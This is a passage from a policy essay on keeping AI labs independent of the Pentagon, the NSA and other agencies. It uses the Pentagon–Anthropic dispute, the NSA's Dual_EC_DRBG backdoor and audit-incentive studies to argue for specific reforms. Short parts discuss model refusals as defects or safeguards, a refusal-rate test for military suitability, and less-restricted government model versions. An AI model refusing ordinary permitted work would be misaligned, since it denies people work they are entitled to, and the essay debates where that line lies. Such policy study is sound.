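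A military customer may see a model's refusal as a defect even when a safety regulator counts it as a safeguard. An official responsible for both buying and regulating models would be under constant pressure to treat safeguards as defects.

Michael negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon and wrote the memo that declared the company a risk. He is now building the system through which labs will report security failures to the government. The Pentagon's rules for the military procurement law require its intelligence chief to assess the risk before it designates a company. The government conceded that it had made procedural errors.

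A better rule would let the Pentagon buy what it wants but not let it declare an American supplier a danger because of a contract dispute. The 2018 act also set up a council of several departments that can recommend exclusions. Congress could require the council to approve any designation of an American company that is based on the company's terms of use. That would probably have stopped a designation written by the Pentagon's own negotiator. It would not stop one that the president wanted, since the council's members all work for him.

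The June letter shows the same limit. Lutnick's department does not buy weapons, so the buyer and the regulator were formally separate, but that separation did not lead to published reasons or a hearing.

### Criteria and time limits

Published criteria would have made it easier to tell a real safety problem from a pretext. For the Pentagon, the obvious criterion is reliability, which it could test by giving every model the same 1,000 lawful military tasks and rejecting any model that refused more than one. A lab's contractual limits would count against it only if they interfered with the tasks, and an erratic model would fail even if its lab set no limits. The test could miss rare refusals or ones that a lab had deliberately hidden, but it would apply to all suppliers equally, and the Pentagon already tests models before it uses them.

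Criteria should also limit the scope of a penalty. If the danger is that Claude might refuse a task in a weapons system, the government can exclude it from weapons systems. Katsas accepted Hegseth's preference for a "clean break" over a slow review of each system, but the Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude, which was enough time to begin a review.

The Commerce Department could publish which kinds of AI capability require an export licence and what evidence it needs before it acts. Security officials would object that this tells foreign spies what the government fears. The department could publish the categories but keep test questions and thresholds secret.

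Urgent orders should also expire. Hegseth's March letter took effect immediately and permanently, and gave Anthropic 30 days to appeal. Congress could let an agency act at once but have the order lapse after 60 days unless the agency has disclosed its unclassified reasons, heard the company's reply and issued full findings. A court or another department should have to approve any extension, because an agency that could renew its own orders might do so indefinitely. Presidents must renew national emergencies every year, and they have kept renewing the one that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979.

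### What courts can and cannot do

Court review worked best at exposing the government's reasons. Anthropic saw the memo behind its designation only after it sued. Under questioning in court, the government abandoned one of the memo's main claims, that the company could tamper with Claude after delivery.

It worked less well as protection. Lin blocked the broadest measures 17 days after Anthropic sued, but her final ruling took 171 days and the D.C. Circuit's took 200. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion in the meantime, weighing a limited financial risk to one company against judicial interference in military supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The majority asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable and resolved doubts in the government's favour, according to the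 law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

The majority's view of procedure is more worrying for anyone who relies on hearings and deadlines. The majority accepted that the Pentagon had not followed the act's required steps before excluding Anthropic, but called the error harmless because a hearing would not have changed Hegseth's mind. On that reasoning, the more firmly an official has already decided, the less the procedure protects the company. Congress could fix this by making an exclusion void if the agency skipped the required steps, except for a short emergency period.

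Congress could also send all challenges to one court, so that an agency can't designate a company under two laws and keep whichever designation survives in court. None of this helps a company that can't afford to sue, or one like OpenAI that received only a request. For requests, the simplest safeguard is to require officials to put them in writing and report them to the congressional committees within a few days.

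### Putting the limits in law

The Pentagon and Anthropic were arguing about uses that Congress had never clearly permitted or forbidden. The main American rule on autonomous weapons, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", is a directive that the Pentagon itself can rewrite. Agencies can also buy commercial data about Americans without a warrant, and AI makes it much easier to turn that data into detailed profiles. The phrase "all lawful uses" therefore left much to the Pentagon's discretion.

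If Congress set the limits, they would apply to every supplier, so the Pentagon couldn't avoid them by switching labs. They would also be easier to enforce, because inspectors general and congressional committees can demand records, while Anthropic can't see what the Pentagon does with Claude. Elected lawmakers would make the decision, which answers the Pentagon's strongest argument. OpenAI says it supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses, and it says in its statement of principles that companies should help "inform those decisions, not make them alone".

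A statute is stronger than a contract clause, but it still depends on somebody being willing to enforce it. For three decades after the Second World War, American telegraph companies secretly gave the NSA and its predecessors copies of international telegrams without warrants. The public learned of this only through congressional investigations in the 1970s, and in 1978 Congress required a court order for much electronic surveillance on American soil. But after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Bush administration got telephone companies to help it bypass that law, and in 2008 Congress protected the companies from lawsuits over their help.

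Congress may also take years to act, or settle on weak limits after lobbying by the Pentagon and its suppliers. Until it acts, contract terms are the only limits that go beyond existing law, so labs should remain free to insist on them and the Pentagon free to walk away. The law could ensure that a lab that refuses the Pentagon's terms loses only the sale. In return, it could require a supplier that withdraws to keep its models running for six months or a year while the military finds a replacement. Amodei repeatedly offered to help with such a transition before Hegseth's deadline expired.

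## Keeping research from being steered by defence and intelligence agencies

The Pentagon and Anthropic fought over how the military could use a finished model. An agency can also influence which models a lab builds next and which dangers its researchers study, usually without having to give orders.

### How research changes without an order

Funding is the most obvious way for agencies to steer research. A research leader who can get funds for only one of two topics will hire people for that one, and after a few years it has staff and equipment that keep the work going. Frontier labs are less exposed to this than universities because they earn so much from other sources, which is why Anthropic could afford to give up its Pentagon contract.

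Labs are more exposed to this influence through demands on their senior staff's time. Classified work happens in secure rooms on separate computers, and the people who do it can't easily hand it over to colleagues. If a lab has 20 people who can lead a large training run, and five of them spend half their time on a classified version of a model, the lab loses an eighth of its most valuable labour, whatever the contract pays.

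Security clearances also divide the staff. The labs employ many foreign nationals, who can rarely get clearance. A cleared researcher may favour a project for reasons that colleagues aren't allowed to hear and so can't dispute, which gives a small cleared group disproportionate say over the research plan.

An agency can also limit what researchers publish. In 1979, NSA director Bobby Inman warned that open publication of cryptography research threatened national security. Two years later, a panel of mostly academics recommended that authors voluntarily send their papers to the agency before publication. Even voluntary review can push cautious researchers towards topics that nobody will question.

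Requests to test or build a particular ability are the hardest channel of influence to judge. Testing whether a model can break into a network requires writing the tools and doing the extra training that bring the ability out, so a safety test can also produce what an intelligence service wants.

### The NSA and public cryptography

The best-documented case of an agency steering civilian research involves encryption. The NSA breaks foreign codes and also protects American communications, so it has reasons to want both weak and strong encryption. NIST, the Commerce Department's standards institute, wants encryption that everyone can trust.

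*Dueling over Dual_EC_DRBG* (Kostyuk and Landau, 2022) traces the relationship between NIST and the NSA back to 1973, when NIST (then called the National Bureau of Standards) asked for proposals for a standard to protect civilian data. NIST had no cryptographers, so the NSA evaluated the entries. IBM's design won, but the NSA pressed for a 56-bit key instead of the 64-bit key IBM had wanted. Each bit doubles the number of possible keys, so the shorter key was 256 times easier to find by trying them all. The NSA also helped to strengthen another part of the design against a form of attack that academics discovered only years later. Outsiders couldn't tell which of the NSA's advice was useful and which was self-serving.

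In 1987 Congress made NIST responsible for civilian standards and told it to draw on the NSA for "technical advice and assistance". A 1989 memorandum between the two agencies gave the NSA a much larger role. It set up a working group with three members from each agency and let either agency take disputes to the secretaries of defence and commerce, where the Pentagon would probably win. NIST's members wanted a digital signature method that industry already used, but they lost. In 1994 NIST approved Clipper, an NSA encryption system that left copies of the keys with the government, although only 2 of 320 public comments supported it.

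NIST did much better when it opened the process. In 1997 it announced a competition for a new encryption standard. It invited cryptographers around the world to attack the 15 full entries, and chose a design by two Belgians. The NSA, which had not entered, later approved the resulting Advanced Encryption Standard for classified data.

### Dual_EC_DRBG

A few years later the NSA got a weak random-number generator, Dual_EC_DRBG, approved as a standard. Encryption depends on keys that nobody can guess, and computers use random-number generators to make them. Dual_EC_DRBG was built on two published points on a mathematical curve, P and Q.

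At each step the generator holds a secret number, r. It releases most of the first coordinate of r × Q as its "random" output and uses r × P to make the next secret number. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but recovering r from the result is practically impossible.

But suppose whoever chose the points knows a number d for which P = d × Q, and sees one block of output, which is often sent unencrypted at the start of an encrypted connection. The generator leaves out 16 bits of the coordinate, so there are 65,536 possibilities to try. Each gives a candidate for r × Q, and multiplying the right one by d gives r × P. That reveals the next secret number, from which they can calculate every later output and any key made from those outputs.

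Nobody outside the NSA has shown that the agency knew d. But in September 2013, *The NSA's Secret Campaign to Crack, Undermine Internet Encryption* (Ball, Borger and colleagues) reported on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The documents described inserting vulnerabilities into commercial encryption and influencing standards, and an NSA memo called getting the standard approved "a challenge in finesse".

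Several safeguards should have stopped the standard, which NIST approved in 2006.

| Safeguard | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| A law putting NIST in charge of civilian standards | The law also told NIST to consult the NSA, and NIST did not expect its adviser to act as an adversary |
| NIST's own experts | It had four cryptographers |
| Public review | The NSA first took the design to two other standards bodies where few academics take part, and many of the proposals that reached NIST were "not very public" |
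| Questions from staff | A NIST researcher who asked where the points came from heard that the NSA did not want this discussed |
| An internal check for a back door | NIST looked for evidence that someone had corrupted the design, and didn't ask whether someone could have |
| Choice for users | The standard offered three other generators, and users could pick their own points, but a product's default decides what most people use |

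Outside researchers showed in 2006 that the design's output was slightly biased, and in 2007 two cryptographers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed publicly that a back door was possible. According to Project Bullrun, a website that documents the affair, the standards bodies did not withdraw the design after these objections. Public criticism had exposed the flaw six years before the leak, but it changed nothing because nobody had a duty to answer it.

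The NSA also had a secret $10 million contract with RSA, a leading security company, as *Secret contract tied NSA and security industry pioneer* (Menn, 2013) revealed in December 2013. Under the contract, RSA made Dual_EC_DRBG the preferred generator in its BSAFE toolkit. The sum was more than a third of what the relevant RSA division had earned the previous year. RSA denied the deal (Kass, 2013, *RSA Heatedly Denies Secret $10 Million NSA Deal*) and said that it never designs or enables back doors. Several current and former employees told Menn that officials had misled the company by presenting the generator as an advance. According to Reuters reporting cited by Kostyuk and Landau, RSA's business staff made the decision rather than its technologists.

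The practical damage is disputed. Experts quoted in MIT Technology Review's *NSA Leak Leaves Crypto-Math Intact but Highlights Known Workarounds* (2013) said the generator was always too slow for wide use, and one called any plot "poorly targeted", but they spoke before the RSA contract became public. The generator was also used in network equipment made by Juniper, apparently at the Pentagon's request. Bloomberg later reported that hackers linked to the Chinese government had changed the generator's parameters in 2012, which let them use the back door themselves.

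This is a strong case under the test for capture by a security agency. Congress had given the NSA an advisory role, the standard moved towards what the NSA wanted, and the agency's own documents describe that intention. The case that RSA lost its independence is a little weaker, because the company may have been deceived rather than bought.

### What NIST changed

NIST advised against the generator within days of the 2013 reports and withdrew it seven months later. An expert panel then examined how it had passed NIST's standards process. In July 2014, NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology concluded in *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* that NIST may ask for the NSA's advice but "must be in a position to assess it and reject it when warranted". The committee asked for more in-house experts, open competitions where suitable, and a review of the rules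 that require NIST to deal with the NSA.

Ronald Rivest, who co-invented one of the most widely used encryption methods, wanted all communication about standards between NIST and the NSA to be in writing and on the public record. NIST did not go quite that far. Under the revised process it published in 2016, it accepts proposed changes to a draft standard only in writing and credits any agency that helps design a standard, though the law may prevent it from naming individual NSA staff. By 2019 NIST had more than three times as many cryptographers as when it approved Dual_EC_DRBG.

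The affair also made others less willing to give the NSA the benefit of the doubt. In 2018 delegates to the International Organization for Standardization declined to add two ciphers designed by the NSA, Simon and Speck, to its main standard for ciphers of that type. Some of them cited the earlier deception, although the designs themselves may well have been sound.

### Did military money change physics?

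The NSA deceived its partners, but an agency may also change open research just by paying for it. Historians have argued about this for decades, using American physics after the Second World War as their example.

The MIT historian David Kaiser (2020) summarises Paul Forman's figures on American funding for basic physics, which grew 25-fold in about 15 years from the eve of the Second World War. Defence-related agencies, including the Atomic Energy Commission, provided 96 percent of the money in 1949 and 98 percent by 1954, even though Congress had created the civilian National Science Foundation in 1950.

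Forman concluded in 1987 that this money had changed the questions physicists asked, drawing them towards devices and techniques that the armed forces could use. He wrote that physicists had only "the illusion of autonomy" and were "far more used by than using American society" (quoted in Wang, *The politics of big science in the Cold War*).

The historian Daniel Kevles, in *Cold war and hot physics*, agrees that defence agencies were the main patrons of civilian science between 1945 and 1957, but disagrees about the effect. In his view, military support made physics more diverse, and most physicists welcomed it, especially after the Korean War began. In his account, physicists kept their own agenda and added new subjects to it.

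The history of the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center offers evidence for Kevles's view. In 1957 Stanford's physicists asked for a machine two miles long and justified it almost entirely by its value to physics. Wang found that they privately preferred the Navy as a sponsor over the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency, because the Navy interfered less with universities. *Device Physics vis-à-vis Fundamental Physics in Cold War America* (2006) makes a similar point about lasers and related fields, Forman's main subject. It follows one physicist, Marlan Scully, whose work on military devices and fundamental studies contributed to each other, but a single career can't settle what happened to a whole discipline.

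Physicists' satisfaction with their work is weak evidence against Forman, because people who like their work may still have chosen it from options set by someone else. But Forman can't show what physicists would have studied without military money, and perhaps there would have been much less physics. To find out, a historian could compare the same field in countries where the military paid for less of it.

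Defence money also built institutions that outlasted any one grant. *Science policy and the Cold War* (2017) quotes the historian Stuart Leslie on the laboratories that universities ran for the armed forces, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory for air defence. The money also changed who became a scientist. By Kaiser's figures, the number of physics doctorates grew twice as fast as the number in all fields combined.

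Unlike the physics departments of 1954, the frontier labs get only a small part of their funding from defence. The Cold War record is therefore a better guide to university AI research and to start-ups that depend on military contracts than to the labs.

### The labs' defence work since 2024

OpenAI announced a partnership with the weapons maker Anduril in December 2024. Rogelberg says the plan was to combine OpenAI's systems with Anduril's data on drone threats to help defend against attacks. In June 2025 the Pentagon gave OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million to develop prototypes for both combat and office work. Building prototypes is closer to research than selling subscriptions, but the public record doesn't show how many researchers worked on them or whether they dropped other work.

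Google's reversal took longer. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, which analysed drone footage for the Pentagon, the company let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It deleted that promise in February 2025. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind co-wrote the explanation, which argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together to support national security. Five months later, Google won a Pentagon contract of the same size as OpenAI's. A desire for the business would explain this sequence at least as well as pressure from the Pentagon would.

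Labs have also made special versions of their models for security customers. In June 2025 Anthropic introduced Claude Gov, the less restricted versions of Claude that the Pentagon used. Anthropic said it had built them on feedback from government customers, and they are better at the languages and intelligence documents that matter to those customers. Here a security customer changed how a model behaves, including when it refuses. But Anthropic itself announced the change, which applied to a separate product, so it doesn't show that the customer redirected the research behind the public models.

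The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after America's nuclear weapons, has clearly influenced safety research, apparently for the better. It worked with Anthropic on a filter that separates dangerous questions about nuclear technology from harmless ones. In 2025 Anthropic reported that the filter was 96 percent accurate in early tests. Few people outside government know enough to build such a filter, and the public benefits if it works.

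The Pentagon wants closer contact with AI labs. In March 2026 it appointed Gavin Kliger as chief data officer and said he would work "directly with America's frontier AI labs", as Reuters' *Pentagon taps former DOGE official to lead its AI efforts* reported. The June 2026 memorandum on getting the best models to security agencies also suggests a move towards closer contact.

### Has an agency redirected a lab's research?

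No public evidence shows that a defence or intelligence agency has redirected a frontier lab's core research or its safety research. Some labs have changed their policies on military work, adapted products for military customers and cooperated on particular tests. In most of these cases the company had an obvious commercial reason.

That is only partly reassuring. It took seven years and a leak of secret documents to expose Dual_EC_DRBG, and most of the AI arrangements are less than three years old. Classified contracts would hide much of the evidence, and the labs now publish little about how they build their models, so outsiders have little to compare.

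Several kinds of record could show redirection:

- a contract that asks for research results and not only for a working product
- research plans from before and after an agency's request, with staff or computing power moved between them
- a safety study that a lab dropped, or a finding it held back, because an agency asked
- accounts from researchers who can say why a project ended

Anyone alleging that an agency steered a lab's research would also have to rule out the lab's own reasons. If a lab moved 50 researchers to cyber defence after a meeting at the NSA, it might have been responding to the agency or to its corporate customers, who want the same thing. The strongest evidence would be a change that cost the lab money or made its public models less safe, with a document showing that the agency had asked for it.

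### Keeping work unclassified by default

An order President Reagan signed in 1985 still sets the general rule for federally funded basic research. Results stay open as far as possible, and if national security requires control, the government has to classify the work. Officials therefore have to make a formal decision instead of pressuring researchers informally.

A lab could write the same rule into its contracts. Work for an agency would start unclassified, and an official who wanted to classify part of it would have to give written reasons and renew them each year. The nuclear filter shows that this can work even on a very sensitive subject, because the government wrote its list of warning signs in a form it could share with Anthropic's engineers.

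The rule protects less in AI than it did in university physics, because AI labs also keep much of their unclassified work secret for commercial reasons. It would still let a lab's own staff, including those without clearances, see and question the work.

Some work has to be classified, and it helps to keep that work separate from other research. In 1973, after protests over military research, MIT gave up its Instrumentation Laboratory, which designed missile guidance systems, but it kept Lincoln Laboratory. A frontier AI lab can't separate the work as cleanly because its classified and public products come from the same model.

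Congress has also tried limiting what research the military may fund. Science for the People's *Resurgent Militarism in Academia* describes the Mansfield Amendment, a Vietnam War-era law that barred the Pentagon from funding research without a direct and apparent relationship to a military function. Congress softened it a year later. The amendment kept the military out of some open-ended research, but it required the research the military still funded to be more closely tied to military uses. Copying it for AI would make sense only if a civilian agency replaced the lost funding.

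### Publishing how much goes to defence

Forman and Kevles could argue about whether military funding had steered American physics because the government's spending figures were public. AI labs don't publish comparable figures, so nobody could have the same argument about them. To help with this, each lab could report once a year what share of its staff and computing power goes to defence and intelligence work.

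A single company-wide figure for defence work would hide how much is drawn from each research area. Suppose 120 of a lab's 4,000 employees, or 3 percent, work on defence. If 30 of them come from a safety team of 150, that team has lost a fifth of its people. The report should therefore give the share for each main research area, and separate the computing power used to train models from the power used to run them for customers.

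Publishing totals would give foreign spies very little help, though agencies may object on those grounds. The US government has published the overall size of its intelligence budget every year since 2007. Deciding what counts as defence or intelligence work is harder. A hacking test may serve both the lab's safety team and the NSA, so the lab should also say which agency asked for a study and who receives the results. An outside auditor would have to check the figures, since a lab that wanted to look independent could classify military work as safety research.

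### The right to refuse

Google's staff showed in 2018 that researchers can stop a project if enough of them object and the company needs them. But within seven years Google had dropped the pledge they won, even though about 200 people at Google DeepMind signed a letter against military contracts in 2024.

A formal right of refusal would let employees turn down defence or classified work without losing pay, shares or the chance of promotion. It should cover people with clearances, who may be unable to tell anyone outside the project what they object to. They would need to be able to take their objections to a cleared person who doesn't manage the project.

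The right to refuse military work protects the employee's conscience more than the lab's research agenda. If every sceptic moves to another team, only enthusiasts are left on the military project, and nobody there will question a doubtful request. Labs could reduce this problem by publishing how many people refused in each research area and by having an outsider review the project. Companies would reasonably want to distinguish refusing work from disrupting it. Google dismissed about 50 people in 2024 over sit-in protests against a contract with the Israeli government, and a right of refusal would not have covered occupying an office.

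### Committees with clearance

Lawmakers on the intelligence committees can see information the public can't, but their record on encryption is mixed. The Senate committee investigated the 56-bit encryption standard and reported in 1978 that the NSA had convinced IBM that a shorter key was enough, but had not tampered with the design. Decades later, an internal NSA history described the shorter key as the result of pressure, which suggests the committee was right that the NSA had influenced the key length but understated how forcefully.

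A committee that reviews AI work would need its own engineers with security clearances and the power to read contracts and research requests, rather than relying on officials' descriptions of them. Each year, it could ask every agency to list all its requests for labs to study, build or withhold something. The lists could stay secret, but the committee should publish the number of requests and say whether it objected to any.

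### Standards bodies that can say no

The tests that define a dangerous model influence research more than most contracts do, because every lab works towards them. CAISI is part of NIST, the institute that the NSA deceived, and is similarly vulnerable because it is small and the agency advising it knows far more about parts of the subject.

The June 2026 order gives the NSA an even stronger position than the 1989 memorandum did, because CAISI cannot reject the result of the NSA's secret benchmark. NIST is still legally required to consult the NSA on security standards, but NIST makes the decision.

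CAISSI could easily adopt NIST's reforms. It would accept agencies' suggestions only in writing, name the agency behind each change to a test, and explain publicly why it accepted or refused the change. It would also have to ask, as NIST did not, whether a test could serve the agency that proposed it, even if nobody can show that it does. For instance, a test that rewards labs for building a stronger hacking model deserves a second look if the agency sponsoring it carries out hacking operations.

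Secret evidence would remain a problem. During its 1997 competition, NIST worried that the NSA might report a classified flaw in an entry, and that NIST would have to reject the entry without explanation. This never happened, but a similar situation is likely with AI because much of what officials know about weapons is classified. Experts from outside the agency who hold security clearances could check such a claim and publish whether they agree.

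Open standards also let cryptographers outside government check claims, which they can't do for the NSA's benchmark. When Anthropic disclosed in November that its models had found a new attack on the next generation of encryption, outside cryptographers could start checking it at once because the designs were public.

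## Using private auditors and outside groups as a check

Government testers, resident inspectors and congressional committees belong to the state, and politicians can dismiss many of them or cut their budgets. Some researchers and lab leaders would therefore hand much of this oversight to private bodies. Others would keep the public overseer and give an outside group the power to monitor it.

### The case for private certifiers

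Dean Ball, who later joined OpenAI, argues in detail for private oversight in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He starts from public choice economics, which treats an agency as a group of people with their own interests and careers. In his view, a central AI regulator would know much less than the labs and would find it hard not to defer to them, even if nobody behaved corruptly. He considers capture likely but not certain.

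Ball worries at least as much about other lobbies. AI threatens the income of lawyers, doctors, teachers, banks and media companies, which include some of the most powerful interest groups in America. A single office with power over AI products would give them one place to apply pressure. They might win a rule requiring a licensed professional to review any AI output that competes with the profession's work. Ball thinks elected legislators should settle such conflicts openly, but fears they would leave the decisions to a supposedly technical agency.

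Governments also adopt technology slowly and often underfund their own agencies. Ball notes that the Commerce Department office that enforces export controls on AI chips runs on outdated computers, although both parties support its mission. CAISI's small budget is a newer example. Labs would hesitate to give commercial secrets to an office that might use them in an enforcement case, and they risk antitrust trouble if they exchange safety information directly with each other. A neutral private body could handle the exchange.

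Ball argues that Americans distrust monopolies almost everywhere except in regulation. Under the plan, the government would authorise several private bodies to check that labs meet a high standard of care. Joining would be voluntary, and labs that joined would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing their models.

Private certifiers could also be a check on capture by security agencies. A president can dismiss CAISI's director but not the head of a private certifier, and an agency that wanted to bury a finding might have to persuade several organisations. The agency could still pressure whichever official grants the licences.

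But a private certifier would depend on the labs for information, as a government office does, and also for income. The legal protection that comes with a certificate makes this worse. If a certificate saved a lab $300 million in expected damages, the lab would have a strong reason to find the certifier that asked the fewest questions. The protection would also block some lawsuits, which are another way for outsiders to obtain a company's records. Ball includes safeguards against such a race to the bottom and claims only that competition reduces the political problems imperfectly, but whether it does depends on whom the certifiers are competing to please.

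### How to pay a private regulator

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, developed a stricter version of the same idea, called regulatory markets. The government would set a target, such as a maximum rate at which a model may give usable help with a biological weapon. Every lab would then have to buy oversight from a licensed private regulator, which would work out how to test whether the lab meets the target.

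Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, used game theory to study how a government should pay private regulators. In their model, a regulator can invest in good tests, at a cost of 1 for each company, or save the money and detect nothing. The companies see its choice before they decide how careful to be. When companies behave safely only if the regulator has invested in good tests, its profit depends on the payment rule as follows, where g is the government's payment for each company.

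| Regulator's choice | Company's response | Flat fee | Bounty for each unsafe company caught | Fee withheld if the regulator missed unsafe behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invest in good tests | Develops safely | g − 1 | −1 | g − 1 |
| Save the money | Cuts corners | g | 0 | 0 |

A flat fee rewards regulators for spending less. A bounty does no better, because a good regulator scares companies into behaving safely and then has no bounties left to collect. Only the rule in the last column, which Bova and colleagues call a "vigilant incentive", makes good testing profitable, and only if g is greater than 1.

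The last column assumes that the government discovers what the regulator missed. Suppose good tests cost a regulator $2 million per lab and the government discovers only half of all missed failures. A lazy regulator then keeps its fee half the time, so the fee must exceed $4 million to make good testing worthwhile. If the government discovers one failure in ten, the fee must exceed $20 million. Private regulation therefore still requires a capable public tester, and Bova and colleagues accept that the government would have to monitor the market closely.

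They also warn against generous fees, since strong deterrence slows companies down even when the risk is low. In their simulations, regulatory markets balanced safety against delay better than direct government regulation did. But the model uses no field data, and it has 50 regulators and 50 AI companies, while the real market has five leading American labs. It also matches companies with regulators, so companies can't shop around for a lenient one.

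### Choosing and paying your own auditor

Credit-rating agencies, private companies that judge how likely borrowers are to repay, show how shopping around can affect private checks. Investors mostly paid for the ratings until the 1970s, when the agencies began to charge the borrowers. Financial regulators also gave the agencies a public function by writing ratings into their rules, for instance to decide which bonds a bank could safely hold.

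Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks packaged risky home loans into securities and needed top ratings to sell them. A bank could approach several rating agencies and pay only the one whose rating it used. The official commission on the crisis found that 83 percent of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its highest rating in 2006 were later downgraded.

The rating agencies may have made honest mistakes, since many people believed that house prices would not fall nationwide. But *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites two studies that suggest bias as well. In one, an agency's internal monitoring team judged complex debt securities more accurately than the team that dealt with clients. The other compared an agency paid by borrowers with one paid by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed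 more when the borrower-paid agency had more business at stake.

Reforms to credit rating mostly left issuers paying for their own ratings. In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a board assign credit rating agencies to new structured-finance securities, but the final law ordered a study instead, and the Securities and Exchange Commission never adopted the plan. In 2013 Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of private auditors.

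### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo and colleagues tested such a reform with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 a court order had required heavily polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured emissions and reported to the regulator. The system had safeguards on paper. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, they could not audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify anyone who filed false reports.

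Nobody trusted the audit results. Plants paid an average of about $480 for an audit, but an honest audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about $800. Some auditors had evidently not taken the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. The researchers left about half under the old system and changed four things for the rest:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
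- They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat rate of about $900 that covered the cost of the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings, unannounced and usually within a couple of weeks. These colleges never audited plants of this kind themselves, so they weren't competing for the work.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter $700.

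The researchers also had the colleges re-check some plants under the old system, without telling the auditors. For soot and dust from boilers, the auditors had reported 93 percent of these plants as within the legal limit, but the re-checks found 59 percent above it. The auditors had put 73 percent of plants just under the limit, but only 19 percent were there. This rules out the explanations that plants were aiming to comply narrowly or that a captured regulator had set the limit at a level they could just meet. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of the old system's readings falsely showed compliance.

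Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. Audit firms that worked under both systems in the same year reported more honestly at the plants the researchers had assigned to them, so the improvement came from the incentives and not from recruiting better auditors. Auditors still reported 39 percent of soot readings as just under the limit, while re-checks found 14 percent there.

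Plants under the new system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, because the regulator acted on the honest audits. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator punished large violations most severely. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the water or electricity of about a tenth of the plants.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, since the researchers introduced them together. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. A plant could still bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody re-checked the readings, and re-checks would achieve little if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to get hired. They also caution that the result may not apply to other industries.

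This approach carries over to AI only in part. A second visit to a chimney measures the same thing as the first, but an AI auditor often has to judge whether a lab's precautions are good enough. Auditors can still repeat some of the work, such as running a fixed set of tests on a stored copy of the model. Random assignment would also help less, because with five labs and perhaps a dozen qualified auditors, each lab would soon know them all.

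With only five labs, a government could afford to re-check part of every audit. Gujarat's 20 percent re-check rate would be too low. In the earlier example of an overseer tempted to hide a flaw, hiding it stopped being worthwhile when the chance of exposure reached 40 percent. A 20 percent chance of a reliable re-check and a 10 percent chance of exposure by other means give a total of only 28 percent.

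### The current schemes

None of the American schemes has adopted Gujarat's main changes. In all of them, each lab chooses and pays its own auditor. Under an industry body, labs would no longer choose their auditors but would still pay for the audits.

| Scheme | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who can dismiss it | Can a security agency limit what it sees or reports? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat experiment | Researchers, at random | Central fund | Not the plant; the regulator could strike it off | Not relevant |
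| California SB 813 | The lab, if it wants an audit | The lab, at market rates | The lab; the state can withdraw its approval | The auditor may remove material from its annual report on national security grounds |
| California AB 1405 | The lab, from a state register | The lab | The lab; the state can strike it off | Only through general secrecy law, as far as the official summary shows |
| Illinois SB 315 | The lab | The lab | The lab, by not hiring it again | Indirectly: the auditor must follow the lab's security rules |
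| White House accord | The company | The company (the accord names no other payer) | The company | The accord has no rule on this |
| Industry body modelled on FINRA | Nobody: one body covers all members | Member companies | Companies have some influence through the board, and a public supervisor has more | Depends on the law that creates it |

In every row, federal secrecy law would also keep an auditor without a clearance away from classified work.

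Illinois is the only state that requires audits. From 2028, the largest developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they have complied with the law and whether their internal controls work, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor must have expertise in frontier model safety. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* adds that neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and that the developer must publish a high-level summary of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

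Illinois's rules resemble the ones that failed in Gujarat, where auditors also had to be qualified and could lose their licence. A lab can't own shares in its auditor, but the auditor still needs the lab to hire it next year. Illinois does have some advantages over Gujarat. Auditors must get the unredacted versions of documents that the lab publishes, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The lab must also keep each full audit report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards (DLA Piper, 2026), so an investigator could later compare the report with the public summary. AI auditors may also care more about their reputation than a small Gujarati firm did, since journalists and rival researchers will read the summaries.

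Illinois's act offers less protection against security agencies. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* lists "lawful activity of the federal government" among the act's exclusions. An auditor therefore has little reason to ask what the Pentagon or the NSA does with a model, or whether a lab changed its precautions to suit them.

Neither of the two laws California signed on September 9, 2026 requires audits. The first requires a state agency to set criteria by January 2028 for approving "independent verification organizations" (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). These organizations may take payment from the labs they assess, but the payment can't depend on the result. The state can withdraw approval for conflicts of interest or misleading reports. The working groups that help write the criteria must include engineers from competing AI companies as well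 as safety experts. This gives the labs a way to influence the criteria, though rivals may also keep an eye on each other.

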